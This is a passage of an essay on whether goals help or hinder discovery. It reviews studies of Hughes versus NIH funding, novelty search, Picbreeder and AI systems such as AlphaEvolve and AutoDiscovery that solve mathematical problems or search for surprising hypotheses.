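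*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) begins with this story and then tests whether scientists do more important work when their funding allows such gambles. It compares NIH grantees with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organisation.

| | Standard NIH project grant | Howard Hughes appointment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the money supports | A project with defined deliverables | A scientist, who can change projects |
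| Usual length | Three to five years | Five years, usually renewed at least once |
| First review | Like any other | Fairly lax |
| After a failed renewal | Funding stops | Funding tapers off over two years |
| Feedback | Varies in depth and quality | Detailed, from eminent scientists |

Gustavo Manso argued in theoretical work that people explore more if their employer tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives prompt feedback. The Hughes programme roughly fits this description in practice. About 16% of investigators lost their appointment at the first review, and 28% of those who remained lost theirs at the second. Publishing more papers improved a scientist's chances at the second review but not at the first.

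The study followed 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with 393 life scientists who had won prestigious prizes for young researchers but still depended on outside grants, mostly from the NIH. Before their appointments, the Hughes investigators had already averaged 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1% for their year, against 3.7 for the prize winners.

To allow for this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's probability *p* of a Hughes appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, type of laboratory and other characteristics. They excluded 49 people who had no reasonable match in the other group. In their preferred calculation, they weighted every Hughes investigator equally and each prize winner in proportion to *p*/(1 − *p*), so a prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance.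 They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

The table converts their estimates into percentages. For example, an estimate of 0.678 means an increase of *e*^0.678 − 1, or 97%.

| Papers published | Hughes advantage, simple comparison | Change over time | Change over time, weighted by *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All papers | 52% | 19% | 39% |
| Most-cited 25% | 67% | 24% | 31% |
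| Most-cited 5% | 108% | 34% | 55% |
| Most-cited 1% | 162% | 44% | 97% |

The advantage is largest for the most-cited papers under every method. Its size is much less certain, since the estimate for the top 1% ranges from 44% to 162% depending on the method. The simple comparison gives a larger advantage than the other methods, which suggests that much of the difference it shows comes from choosing unusually able people.

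Selection may also explain some of the remaining difference. The weighting adjusts only for characteristics that the researchers could measure, and comparing changes over time removes only differences between people that stay constant. A Hughes panel that read a candidate's plans might have recognised someone who was about to do important work anyway. The timing is some evidence against this, because the two groups' output stayed close for about three years after the appointments and separated only after four or five. New projects that took time to produce results would explain this delay, but so could a panel that was good at spotting promise.

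The institute's generous budgets are another possible explanation. Hughes investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The study can't show how much of the advantage would remain if NIH grantees received equally large grants with the usual conditions.

### Failures and new topics

If Hughes investigators took more risks, they should also have failed more often. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a "flop" if its citation rank was below that of the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. After adjustment, the Hughes group had roughly a third more flops. Azoulay and colleagues think this is hard to explain by talent alone, since scientists chosen only for being better should have had fewer flops.

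The higher number of flops is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Hughes investigators also published more papers of every kind. In the weighted comparisons, they published about 25% more papers than the prize winners and had 31% to 37% more flops, so any given paper was only slightly more likely to flop. The unadjusted averages were almost identical, at 3.5 flops for Hughes investigators and 3.4 for the prize winners. The study also could not count projects that scientists abandoned without publishing, which are probably the most common kind of failure.

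The evidence on novelty comes from the subject keywords that the US National Library of Medicine attaches to papers. About 8.5% of the keywords on the Hughes group's later papers had also appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners, so the Hughes group had moved slightly further from their old subjects. Their keywords were also newer, but only by about 3%, or roughly seven months, when the average keyword was 23 years old. A wider range of journals cited their work. These differences are all in the direction that Manso's theory predicts, but the shift in what people studied was modest.

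### Peer review and risk

NIH panels gave slightly worse scores to grant applications from Hughes investigators than to those from the prize winners. This could mean that reviewers dislike exploratory work, or that scientists who already have Hughes money put less effort into their NIH applications.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined the question with much more data in the working paper *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*. They studied which grants the NIH renewed, using 103,164 funding periods of its main type of project grant between 1980 and 2015. They define risk as uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. There is no agreed way to measure this, so they used four measures, all based on what the first funding period produced. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth, after allowing for differences between investigators, institutions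 and grants.

| Measure | What counts as risky | Difference in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme outcomes | Great successes or complete failures | −9.5 | −20.5% |
| Disruptiveness | Work that challenges existing knowledge | −11.1 | −24.4% |
| Pivoting | A move away from the investigator's earlier work | −6.9 | −15.2% |
| Standing out | A subject unlike those of others in the field | −4.0 | −9.5% |

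Novel research, by contrast, was more likely to win renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt treat novelty and risk as separate, because a scientist can study something new by a method that is almost sure to work. However, the penalty for risk was larger in more novel areas and for inexperienced investigators.

The four measures agree, which is good evidence that riskier grants are less likely to continue but weaker evidence that reviewers object to risk. Because the measures depend on results, a panel that turned down a grant after several failures may have been judging the failures. The public data also cover only applications that the NIH funded, so they don't show whether a scientist was refused a renewal or never applied for one. This matters most for pivoting, since someone who has moved to a new subject may prefer to apply for a new grant. On the other hand, the study leaves out projects that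 reviewers rejected at the start, so Azoulay and Greenblatt think it understates the penalty for risk.

Some penalty may be justified, because a public funder has to account for its failures. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the current penalty is too large, partly because patents cited papers from the riskier renewed grants more often. This could be because reviewers held those grants to a higher standard, or because risky research has more valuable results when it works.

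### Freedom to change course and having no goal

Hughes investigators have goals, although people sometimes cite the Hughes result as an argument for research without them. When they come up for renewal, they submit a short research plan for the next five years along with their five best papers, but they can abandon a plan without losing their funding. The study therefore supports giving very able scientists freedom, patience, feedback and money together. It does not compare Hughes investigators with scientists who had no goal.

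Scientists can use such freedom in different ways. Capecchi knew what he wanted to do and used his freedom to keep doing it, while Reis e Sousa's team used theirs to leave their original question. Among the eight current and former Hughes investigators whom Azoulay and colleagues questioned, some had been eager to start a particular new project, such as work on another disease or in another organism. Others had followed their existing research into something new.

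A funder can also choose the subject and still let researchers change direction, which may be one reason the NIH's targeted calls did not produce fewer unexpected topics than its ordinary grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding scheme, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. The changes included pursuing more ambitious programmes and hypotheses that others thought unlikely to succeed. These scientists would still have had goals, but they would have chosen them themselves.

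## Computer experiments on searching with and without a goal

Researchers can use computers to compare searching with a goal and searching without one, which the Hughes study could not do, because a programmer can run the same search twice and change only what it rewards. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists then at the University of Central Florida, ran the best-known experiments of this kind. They found that a program could reach a goal more often when it was rewarded for novelty instead of progress toward the goal, and they later argued that much the same is true of science and invention.

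### How a goal can mislead a search

Most search programs score each candidate by how close it comes to the goal and then build on the candidates with the best scores. This fails if the objective is deceptive, which means that the measure of progress leads the search away from the stepping stones it needs. (A stepping stone is an intermediate result without which a later one could not be reached.)

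The small maze below has this problem. The number in each open square is its straight-line distance from the exit.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | Start, 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Wall | Exit, 0 |
| **B** | 4.1 | Wall | Wall | Wall | 1.0 |
| **C** | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

A robot that always moves closer to the exit goes from A1 to A3 and gets stuck. The only way out of the maze is down to C1, which is further from the exit than the start is, then along row C and up. No square on that route is closer to the exit than the dead end until B5, one step from the exit. A program that keeps only the robots closest to the exit would therefore discard those that had started along the right route.

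The problem here is the distance measure, not the goal. Measured along the corridors, C1 is six steps from the exit and A3 is ten, so a program using this distance would go directly to the exit. But someone would already have to know the route to supply that measure.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the fullest account of their alternative, novelty search, which rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer first chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, it can simply be the position where the robot ended up. The program then repeats these steps:

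1. Test each candidate and record its behaviour.
2. Find the *k* most similar behaviours among the current candidates and in an archive of past ones.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from those *k* neighbours.
4. If the score is above a set threshold, add the behaviour to the archive.
5. Produce new candidates by altering and combining those with the highest scores.

In symbols, the novelty *ρ* of a candidate *x* is

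*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + dist(*x*, *μ*₂) + … + dist(*x*, *μₖ*)]

where *μ*₁ to *μₖ* are the nearest neighbours and "dist" is whatever measure of difference the designer has chosen.

Suppose that *k* is 2 and that four robots in the small maze have ended at A1, A2, A3 and A3. Another robot that ends at A3 has two neighbours at distance 0, so its novelty is 0. A robot that ends at C1 is 2.0 from A1 and about 2.2 from A2, so its novelty is about 2.1. The program will build on the second robot, although it finished further from the exit than any of the others. (Lehman and Stanley squared the distances, which would not change the order here.)

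The program checks whether each candidate has reached the goal, but uses the result only to stop the search. Its alterations are therefore still a form of blind variation, and the search is not goal-directed invention, even though somebody has stated a problem.

### The maze and walking experiments

In the main experiment, the candidates were small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors for nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the exit. Lehman and Stanley used an existing method called NEAT, which starts with very simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. In separate runs, they rewarded novelty, closeness to the exit, or a random score. They ran each version 40 times on each of two mazes, testing up to 250,000 robots per run.

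| What the search rewarded | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average robots tested | Hard maze: runs solved | Hard maze: average robots tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | Not given |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | Not given | 4 of 40 | Not given |

On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than choosing robots at random. (The paper elsewhere reports four successes for this method, which doesn't change the conclusion.) The comparison with random selection shows that novelty search did not succeed simply by searching at random. On the medium maze, where the dead ends were less misleading, rewarding closeness to the exit worked every time but took about three times as long as novelty search.

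Lehman and Stanley had designed both mazes to be deceptive, so the results can't show how often goals mislead a search. Their later paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), reports that novelty search also did better on a wide variety of randomly generated problems. In hundreds of random mazes, both methods failed more often as the mazes became more complicated, but the goal-directed search deteriorated much sooner.

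The walking experiment was harder. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to get as far as it could, and its only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. Rewarding distance tends to favour robots that fall forwards, while a robot that has begun to swing its legs usually falls over at once and scores badly. Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for the search that rewarded distance. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with distance search. About 80% of the novelty runs found a repeating gait, while more than 40% of the distance runs settled on fewer than four steps.

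This result is less clear-cut than the maze result. The experiment had no random-selection group, and individual runs varied a lot around the average of 4.04 metres. The two searches also used different information. Novelty search compared the robots' positions second by second, while the distance reward used only where they started and finished. Lehman and Stanley argue that adding the timing to the distance reward would have favoured a particular style of walking. That may be true, but some of the improvement could still have come from the extra information.

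Other researchers have had similar results. Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different evolutionary method. Solutions came fastest when he rewarded novelty alone, but they were more exact when he rewarded both novelty and closeness to the exit.

### Picbreeder

Picbreeder was an experimental website where users could evolve images, share them and continue evolving each other's, as Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe in *Picbreeder*. The site showed 15 images at a time. The user chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated these to produce a new set. After seven years, according to Stanley in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, the site had over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 evolved images, some of which looked surprisingly like cars, butterflies or faces.

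A separate small neural network generated each picture. The network took the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and returned the brightness or colour at that point. Picbreeder used NEAT, so the networks started simple and grew.

The most famous picture is a skull. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who picked them were not trying to make a skull. People who came to the site wanting to make a particular picture, such as a flower, usually failed and were often frustrated.

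Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, asked whether the same algorithm could find Picbreeder's images again when given them as targets. They chose six images and replaced the human user with a program that compared each candidate with the target on the brightness of each pixel and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. For a candidate value *c* and a target value *t*, the error was 1 − *e*^(−5|*c* − *t*|). A candidate's score was 1 minus the square of its average error, and a score of 0.75 counted as success.

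The search had 150 candidates per generation instead of 15, and ran for up to 30,000 generations. The table shows the results of 20 runs for each image, with averages for the successful runs.

| Image | Runs that succeeded | Generations when aiming | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections when aiming | Connections on Picbreeder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
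| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

Woolley and Stanley had tested whether the search failed because the program compared images badly. They gave it the right network structure for the simplest image, so that it only had to adjust the strengths of five connections, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 135 generations. They also argue that a better comparison would have made the search do worse. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so the more accurately a program measures resemblance to an eye, the more heavily it will penalise them.

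The experiment still made two changes at once, adding a target and removing the human judges. People might have guided the search towards the eye better than a pixel comparison did. Picbreeder users had trouble reaching a chosen picture, which is some evidence against this, but Woolley and Stanley did not test it systematically.

The comparison is also unequal because Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after Picbreeder users had found them. The skull's 74 generations include only its own ancestors, not the thousands of other images that people bred along the way. Nobody could have relied on Picbreeder to produce a skull. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the same one again from scratch. They reply that such a search should be judged by whether it keeps producing interesting images, which Picbreeder did. That standard is reasonable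 for a programme of exploration but of little use to someone who needs a particular image.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) did reproduce the skull by aiming for it. They rearranged the Picbreeder network into layers and gave its connections new random strengths. They then trained it with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the connections to reduce the difference between the network's output and the target. The trained network drew a skull that looked identical to the original.

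Woolley and Stanley's failure with the skull was therefore partly due to their search method, which made random changes and kept the ones that scored well. It doesn't show that aiming at the skull was hopeless. However, Kumar and colleagues had a finished skull to copy, and an inventor has no finished example to work from.

The two networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides of the face become symmetrical only in the last layer. Kumar and colleagues call the first arrangement a "unified factored representation", because the network stores each regularity once and keeps features separate. They call the second a "fractured entangled representation".

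In the Picbreeder network, gradually strengthening or weakening one connection can open the skull's mouth or make it wink. The same kind of change distorts the whole picture in the trained network. Kumar and colleagues attribute this difference to the order in which the features appeared. Picbreeder users found a symmetrical pattern between generations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later images inherited it. The other network was trained to produce the skull directly, without having to find symmetry first.

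A search without a target might therefore produce results that are easier to build on. However, the evidence comes from a toy problem, and the paper analyses only three pictures. Its authors say they are not trying to show that Picbreeder's method is superior. Picbreeder networks also started small and grew, which may have helped. But Woolley and Stanley's networks grew in the same way and still ended up with unnecessary connections.

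Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the internal difference matters in practice. They repeatedly retrained each network on part of its picture, for example opening and then closing the skull's mouth, and measured the damage to the rest. After 30 cycles, the Picbreeder networks had suffered less damage on all four changes that suited their structure. When the change was an X painted on one side of the skull, every kind of network did badly.

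Those four changes came from adjusting the Picbreeder networks, which gave them an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore used image-editing software to make a skull with a differently opened mouth and one with a smaller nose. The Picbreeder network still forgot less, although some other edits did not work as well. Its structure seems to help with variations on what it already draws, but not with arbitrary changes.

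### The case against ambitious goals

Stanley and Lehman extended the argument to science, art, education and careers in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. FoAM's reading notes of the same title, which include long extracts, give the book's central claim that the greatest achievements become less likely when people make them objectives. The book argues that this is because stepping stones rarely resemble what they lead to. Early computers needed vacuum tubes, but nobody thinking only about computation would have thought to invent them. Microwave ovens came from radar tubes, after Percy Spencer noticed that one had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket.

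Stanley and Lehman accept that goals work when they are modest, meaning one stepping stone away. This fits much of the historical record, such as BASF's work on Haber's reaction, which already worked in the laboratory. But it also makes the thesis hard to test. People can usually count the missing stepping stones only after someone has crossed them, so a defender can call any planned success modest. *Abandoning Objectives* has a similar problem, since it defines a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable search fails to solve in a reasonable time. If hard problems are deceptive by definition, the claim that goals mislead people on them is not a discovery.

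The book also suggests that almost no prerequisite of a major invention "was invented with that invention in mind". Even if this is true, the inventors may still have had goals. Engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio and magnetrons for radar. The computer example, like the TRACES history of ferrites, shows that one project can depend on the results of other projects with different aims. A society could get this benefit by letting many people pursue many goals, without asking anyone to work without one.

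Goals can also help people recognise a stepping stone that somebody else finds, as Szilard's goal of a chain reaction did when he heard about fission. Stanley and Lehman reject the compromise of keeping an ambitious goal while staying open-minded about the route, because people's open-mindedness can't stop a misleading goal from leading them the wrong way. Their objection applies to someone who judges every step by whether it seems to bring the goal closer, but Szilard used his goal to judge what a new finding was good for.

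### What novelty search depends on

Novelty search works well only if there are not too many useless ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley showed this by removing two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could then wander into the empty space outside, where each new stopping place counted as novel. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 39 of 40 with the walls in place. Rewarding closeness to the exit did no better, solving it in 2 of 100.

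Lehman and Stanley generally reply that the real world also limits a search. A walking robot can move in only so many ways, so a search for new behaviors soon exhausts the ways of falling over. This is plausible for robots but less clear for research, where a scientist could spend a career measuring things nobody has bothered to measure. Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search may not suit some problems, such as classifying patterns, where nothing like physics limits what a candidate can do. They have also tried rewarding novelty only in candidates that meet a minimum standard.

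A more serious difficulty is that the designer uses knowledge of the goal when choosing how to describe behaviour. In the maze, the goal was to reach a particular place, and the description recorded where each robot ended up. Describing the robots by how often they turned left would probably have been much less successful. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the description should distinguish the kinds of behaviour one hopes to find.

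They tested how much this choice matters by varying the description on the hard maze:

- **More detail.** Recording the robot's position up to 200 times per run, which gives 400 numbers, did not make the search significantly slower.
- **Less detail.** Dividing the maze into a grid and recording only the final square made little difference unless the grid was very coarse. With 16 squares, the search needed about 117,000 robots on average, roughly three times as many as before.
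- **The wrong detail.** Recording only the robot's distance from the exit reduced the successes to 11 of 40. Robots in completely different parts of the maze could then look the same.

So the description can be imprecise, as long as it does not hide the stepping stones. Even the coarse grid was a map of the maze. A designer who knows which features matter can supply such a description, but nobody knows which features matter for an unknown unknown.

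Picbreeder relied on human taste in a similar way. Its users had no common target, but they didn't choose at random. Kumar and colleagues note that people find symmetry and other regularities beautiful, and suggest that users may have had some feeling for which images would lead to more interesting ones. The founders reply that individual preferences conflicted, so the site as a whole wasn't pursuing any particular goal. That answers the charge that it had a hidden goal, but shared taste may still have guided much of the search, as Lenat's list of criteria for interesting concepts did in AM.

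### Methods that combine goals with diversity

Later programs keep a variety of candidates and also reward good performance. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, stores candidates in a grid. The designer chooses the features that define the grid, such as a robot's height and weight, and a measure of performance, such as its speed. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a candidate from the grid at random.
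2. Alter it and test the result.
3. Find the square that matches the new candidate's features.
4. Store it there if the square is empty or if it performs better than the current occupant.

A tall, heavy robot therefore competes only with other tall, heavy robots. Suppose one of these robots is slow, but a small change to it produces a fast robot of medium height. A search that rewarded only speed would have discarded the slow robot first. MAP-Elites keeps it as the fastest tall, heavy robot found so far, and its fast descendant goes into a different square. The performance measure still determines which candidate survives in each square.

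Go-Explore applies a related idea to tasks that involve a long series of actions, such as video games in which points are rare. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and how it reached them. It picks one, returns to it, and then tries new actions from there. It adds any new kind of situation to the archive, and replaces an earlier record when it finds a better way to reach the same situation. In the small maze, it could go back to A1 or B1 after getting stuck at A3, whereas a search that stored only the position closest to the exit could not.

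According to Kumar and colleagues, experiments with these and similar methods showed that letting a search switch goals improved both its performance and the variety of good solutions it found. Lehman and Stanley helped develop Go-Explore, and had already suggested in 2011 using novelty search to find a rough solution and a conventional goal to refine it. In the book, they are less hopeful, saying that a hybrid of novelty and objectives can only be imperfect. They cite the No Free Lunch theorems in support, but those apply to novelty search too.

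Given these programs, a strict choice between having a goal and having none seems unnecessary. In practice, people running a search must decide how many apparently unpromising results to keep while pursuing the goal, and keeping them takes money or computing time. They must also decide which differences are worth preserving. If height and weight define the grid in MAP-Elites, a slow robot with an unusual knee joint will lose its place to any faster robot of the same size, even if a later design would have needed that joint.

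## What AI systems have discovered

MAP-Elites preserves only the kinds of variety its designer thought to specify. Large language models, which developers train on text, may loosen this restriction because they can propose ideas and judge them in words. Since 2025, systems built on these models have produced new results in mathematics, and the company Anthropic has claimed a discovery in biology.

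In the best-verified cases, a person stated the problem and a computer could check the answer. A few systems also choose what to investigate. These systems are a better test of whether a machine can find something nobody had thought to ask about, but their results are harder to judge.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for computer programs that solve a stated problem. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate and gives it a score. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system then repeats four steps:

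1. Take some earlier programs and their scores from a database.
2. Show them to a language model and ask it to propose changes.
3. Run the changed program and score it.
4. Add promising programs to the database, so that later proposals can build on them.

The database is partly modelled on MAP-Elites, so it keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the standard method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice reduces the 4×4 case to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in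 about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

This is goal-directed invention. The language model's proposals are far from random, but neither the model nor its users can predict which will work, so the evaluator has to run them. Someone must also be able to write the evaluator, which limits AlphaEvolve to known unknowns with a measurable answer.

### Epoch AI's test on Erdős problems

Partial progress on many mathematical problems can't be usefully scored, because a proof is either valid or not. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, built a test from such problems and described it in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them on a website, listed 652 as unsolved and chose 68 that he thought both important and difficult.

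Problem 1 in Bloom's catalogue concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. One example is {3, 5, 6, 7}. Another is {1, 2, 4, 8}, which can be extended indefinitely by doubling. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set is at least some fixed fraction of the largest number in the doubling set of the same size.

To solve a problem, an AI system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Epoch gave each of five models one attempt at every problem in the set. Only GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that Epoch tested before its release, solved any. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups.

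| | Fixed-budget test | All attempts with Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit per attempt | $300 and 72 hours | Varied, often higher |
| Problems solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Total computing cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |

Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but obtaining the five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, or more than $44,000 per problem solved, because most of the money went on failed attempts. The cost of the successful attempts alone therefore greatly understates the cost of such discoveries. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, disproved Erdős's conjecture about sets in two of four, and proved another conjecture in only one of three.

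AI companies' own announcements often have this problem. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that an OpenAI researcher acknowledged failures on other major problems, but that the company did not disclose how many. *FRONTIERMATH ERDŐS* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper behind Epoch's test, argues that such demonstrations fall short of a systematic study. Epoch's test is itself limited because a model must also write its solution in Lean, which can be a large project in itself. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that was not yet in Lean's library.

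### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the same 68 problems, reports that these manuscripts solved many of them at once. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 (25%) had solutions, counting those from any source, compared with 3% in Epoch's fixed-budget test, though OpenAI was not working within Epoch's limits.

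Many of OpenAI's manuscripts come with Lean proofs, which remove nearly all doubt about the reasoning. OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). But as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained about the August results, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. A mismatch is relatively unlikely for Epoch's 68 problems, because most of the formal statements came from an existing public library and Bloom reviewed the ones that Epoch had generated with AI. The release as a whole is harder to assess, because experts need time to read hundreds of manuscripts.

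Lean also can't show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had instead found published solutions that Bloom did not know about, which is why his website listed the problems as open.

An AI system can solve a stated problem by an unexpected route. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier case in which an AI solved a problem it had not chosen, using a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. The solution resembles what Yaqub calls Mertonian serendipity, and it was also a stepping stone for later work.

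### AutoDiscovery and Bayesian surprise

AutoDiscovery starts with a dataset and no research question. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, built it to look for results that change a language model's mind. KEKADA also followed up surprises, but AutoDiscovery deliberately searches for them. (Novelty search takes no account of what anyone expected.)

The language model generates a hypothesis about the data, such as that lakes with more species of fish are warmer. The system asks the model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the yes answers, *k*₁. The answers vary because the model's output is partly random. The system then writes and runs code to test the hypothesis, shows the model the result, and asks *n* times again, this time counting *k*₂ yes answers.

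Agarwal and colleagues turn these counts into two Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a probability:

Before: Beta(1 + *k*₁, 1 + *n* − *k*₁)

After: Beta(1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂, 1 + 2*n* − *k*₁ − *k*₂)

The model's degree of belief is the average of Beta(*a*, *b*), which is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far the second differs from the first. AutoDiscovery counts a result as surprising only if the average also crosses 0.5, which means the model has changed which way it leans.

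The examples below use invented answers, with *n* = 10.

| Hypothesis | Yes before | Yes after | Belief before | Belief after | Bayesian surprise | Counts as surprising? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.43 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.58 | No |
| C | 6 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Yes |

For hypothesis A, the distribution changes from Beta(9, 3) to Beta(10, 12), so belief falls from 9/12 to 10/22. The evidence on B changes the distribution slightly more than the evidence on C does, but it only strengthens the prior belief, so it doesn't count. The search rewards A and C equally, although A was a much bigger surprise.

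AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new one builds on the results along its branch. To decide where to continue, it gives each branch a score:

(surprises found ÷ visits) + *C* × √(2 × ln(visits to the parent) ÷ visits)

The first part favours branches that have already produced surprises, and the second favours branches the system has rarely tried. The constant *C* sets the balance between them.

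Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. They then asked people with advanced degrees in science or engineering to judge results from four of the datasets, with three people rating each hypothesis. The table compares Bayesian surprise with simpler rewards, which the system got by prompting the language model for a judgment.

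| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| Model says it is surprised | 11% | 76% | 80% |
| Model says it is interesting | 15% | 74% | 78% |
| Model says it is useful | 21% | 73% | 78% |

Measuring a change in the model's answers was a far better way to find results that surprise people than asking the model for its opinion. But the raters found those results no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues think people's ideas of what is interesting or useful may be too subjective to guide a search. It may also be that many true and surprising facts about a dataset don't matter very much.

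Testing hundreds of hypotheses on one dataset will produce some patterns by chance, and a search for surprises may be especially likely to keep them. Reviewers checked 175 of the experiments on one dataset and found about 98% valid and correctly coded, but this does not show that the results would hold in new data. The system also can't investigate anything the dataset's creators did not record.

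Other researchers have looked for serendipity more directly. In *OPERATIONALIZING SERENDIPITY*, Yao, Samantray and colleagues (2025) describe SciLink, a system they designed for materials research. It turns observations into claims, even observations unrelated to the original experiment, and checks the literature to see whether the claims are new. The paper presents its examples as demonstrations, not discoveries. In *Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge Graphs*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find unexpected uses for existing drugs, as Pfizer did with sildenafil. The models retrieved known facts well, but nearly all struggled to find answers that were both surprising and relevant.

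### Ideas that researchers are unlikely to have

A language model learns from what people have written, so when asked for new ideas it may suggest ones that researchers would soon have had anyway. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried to find ideas that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose.

They took 16,068 papers about language models and reduced them to 273 "idea atoms", each a short description of a technique or method. One program learned which atoms tend to appear together in a paper, and its score *C* measures whether a combination is coherent. Another learned which atoms tend to appear in the same person's work. Its score *U* is high if no group of existing authors seems likely to produce the combination. After putting both scores on the same scale, Artiles and colleagues ranked every possible set of three atoms, about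 3.35 million in all, by

*F* = (1 − *β*) × *C* + *β* × *U*

When *β* is 0, the combinations that look most like ordinary papers rank highest, and when it is 1, those furthest from anyone's past work do, whether or not they make sense. Artiles and colleagues set *β* to 0.7 to generate ideas, then had a language model turn each of the top 300 combinations into a short proposal.

They also tested whether the scores could predict later research. Using only papers from before 2025, they ranked about 1.14 million combinations and checked how many of the top 10,000 appeared in papers published in 2025.

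| Weight on unavailability (*β*) | Combinations that appeared in 2025 | Of these, never together in an earlier paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected by chance | 21 | 12 |

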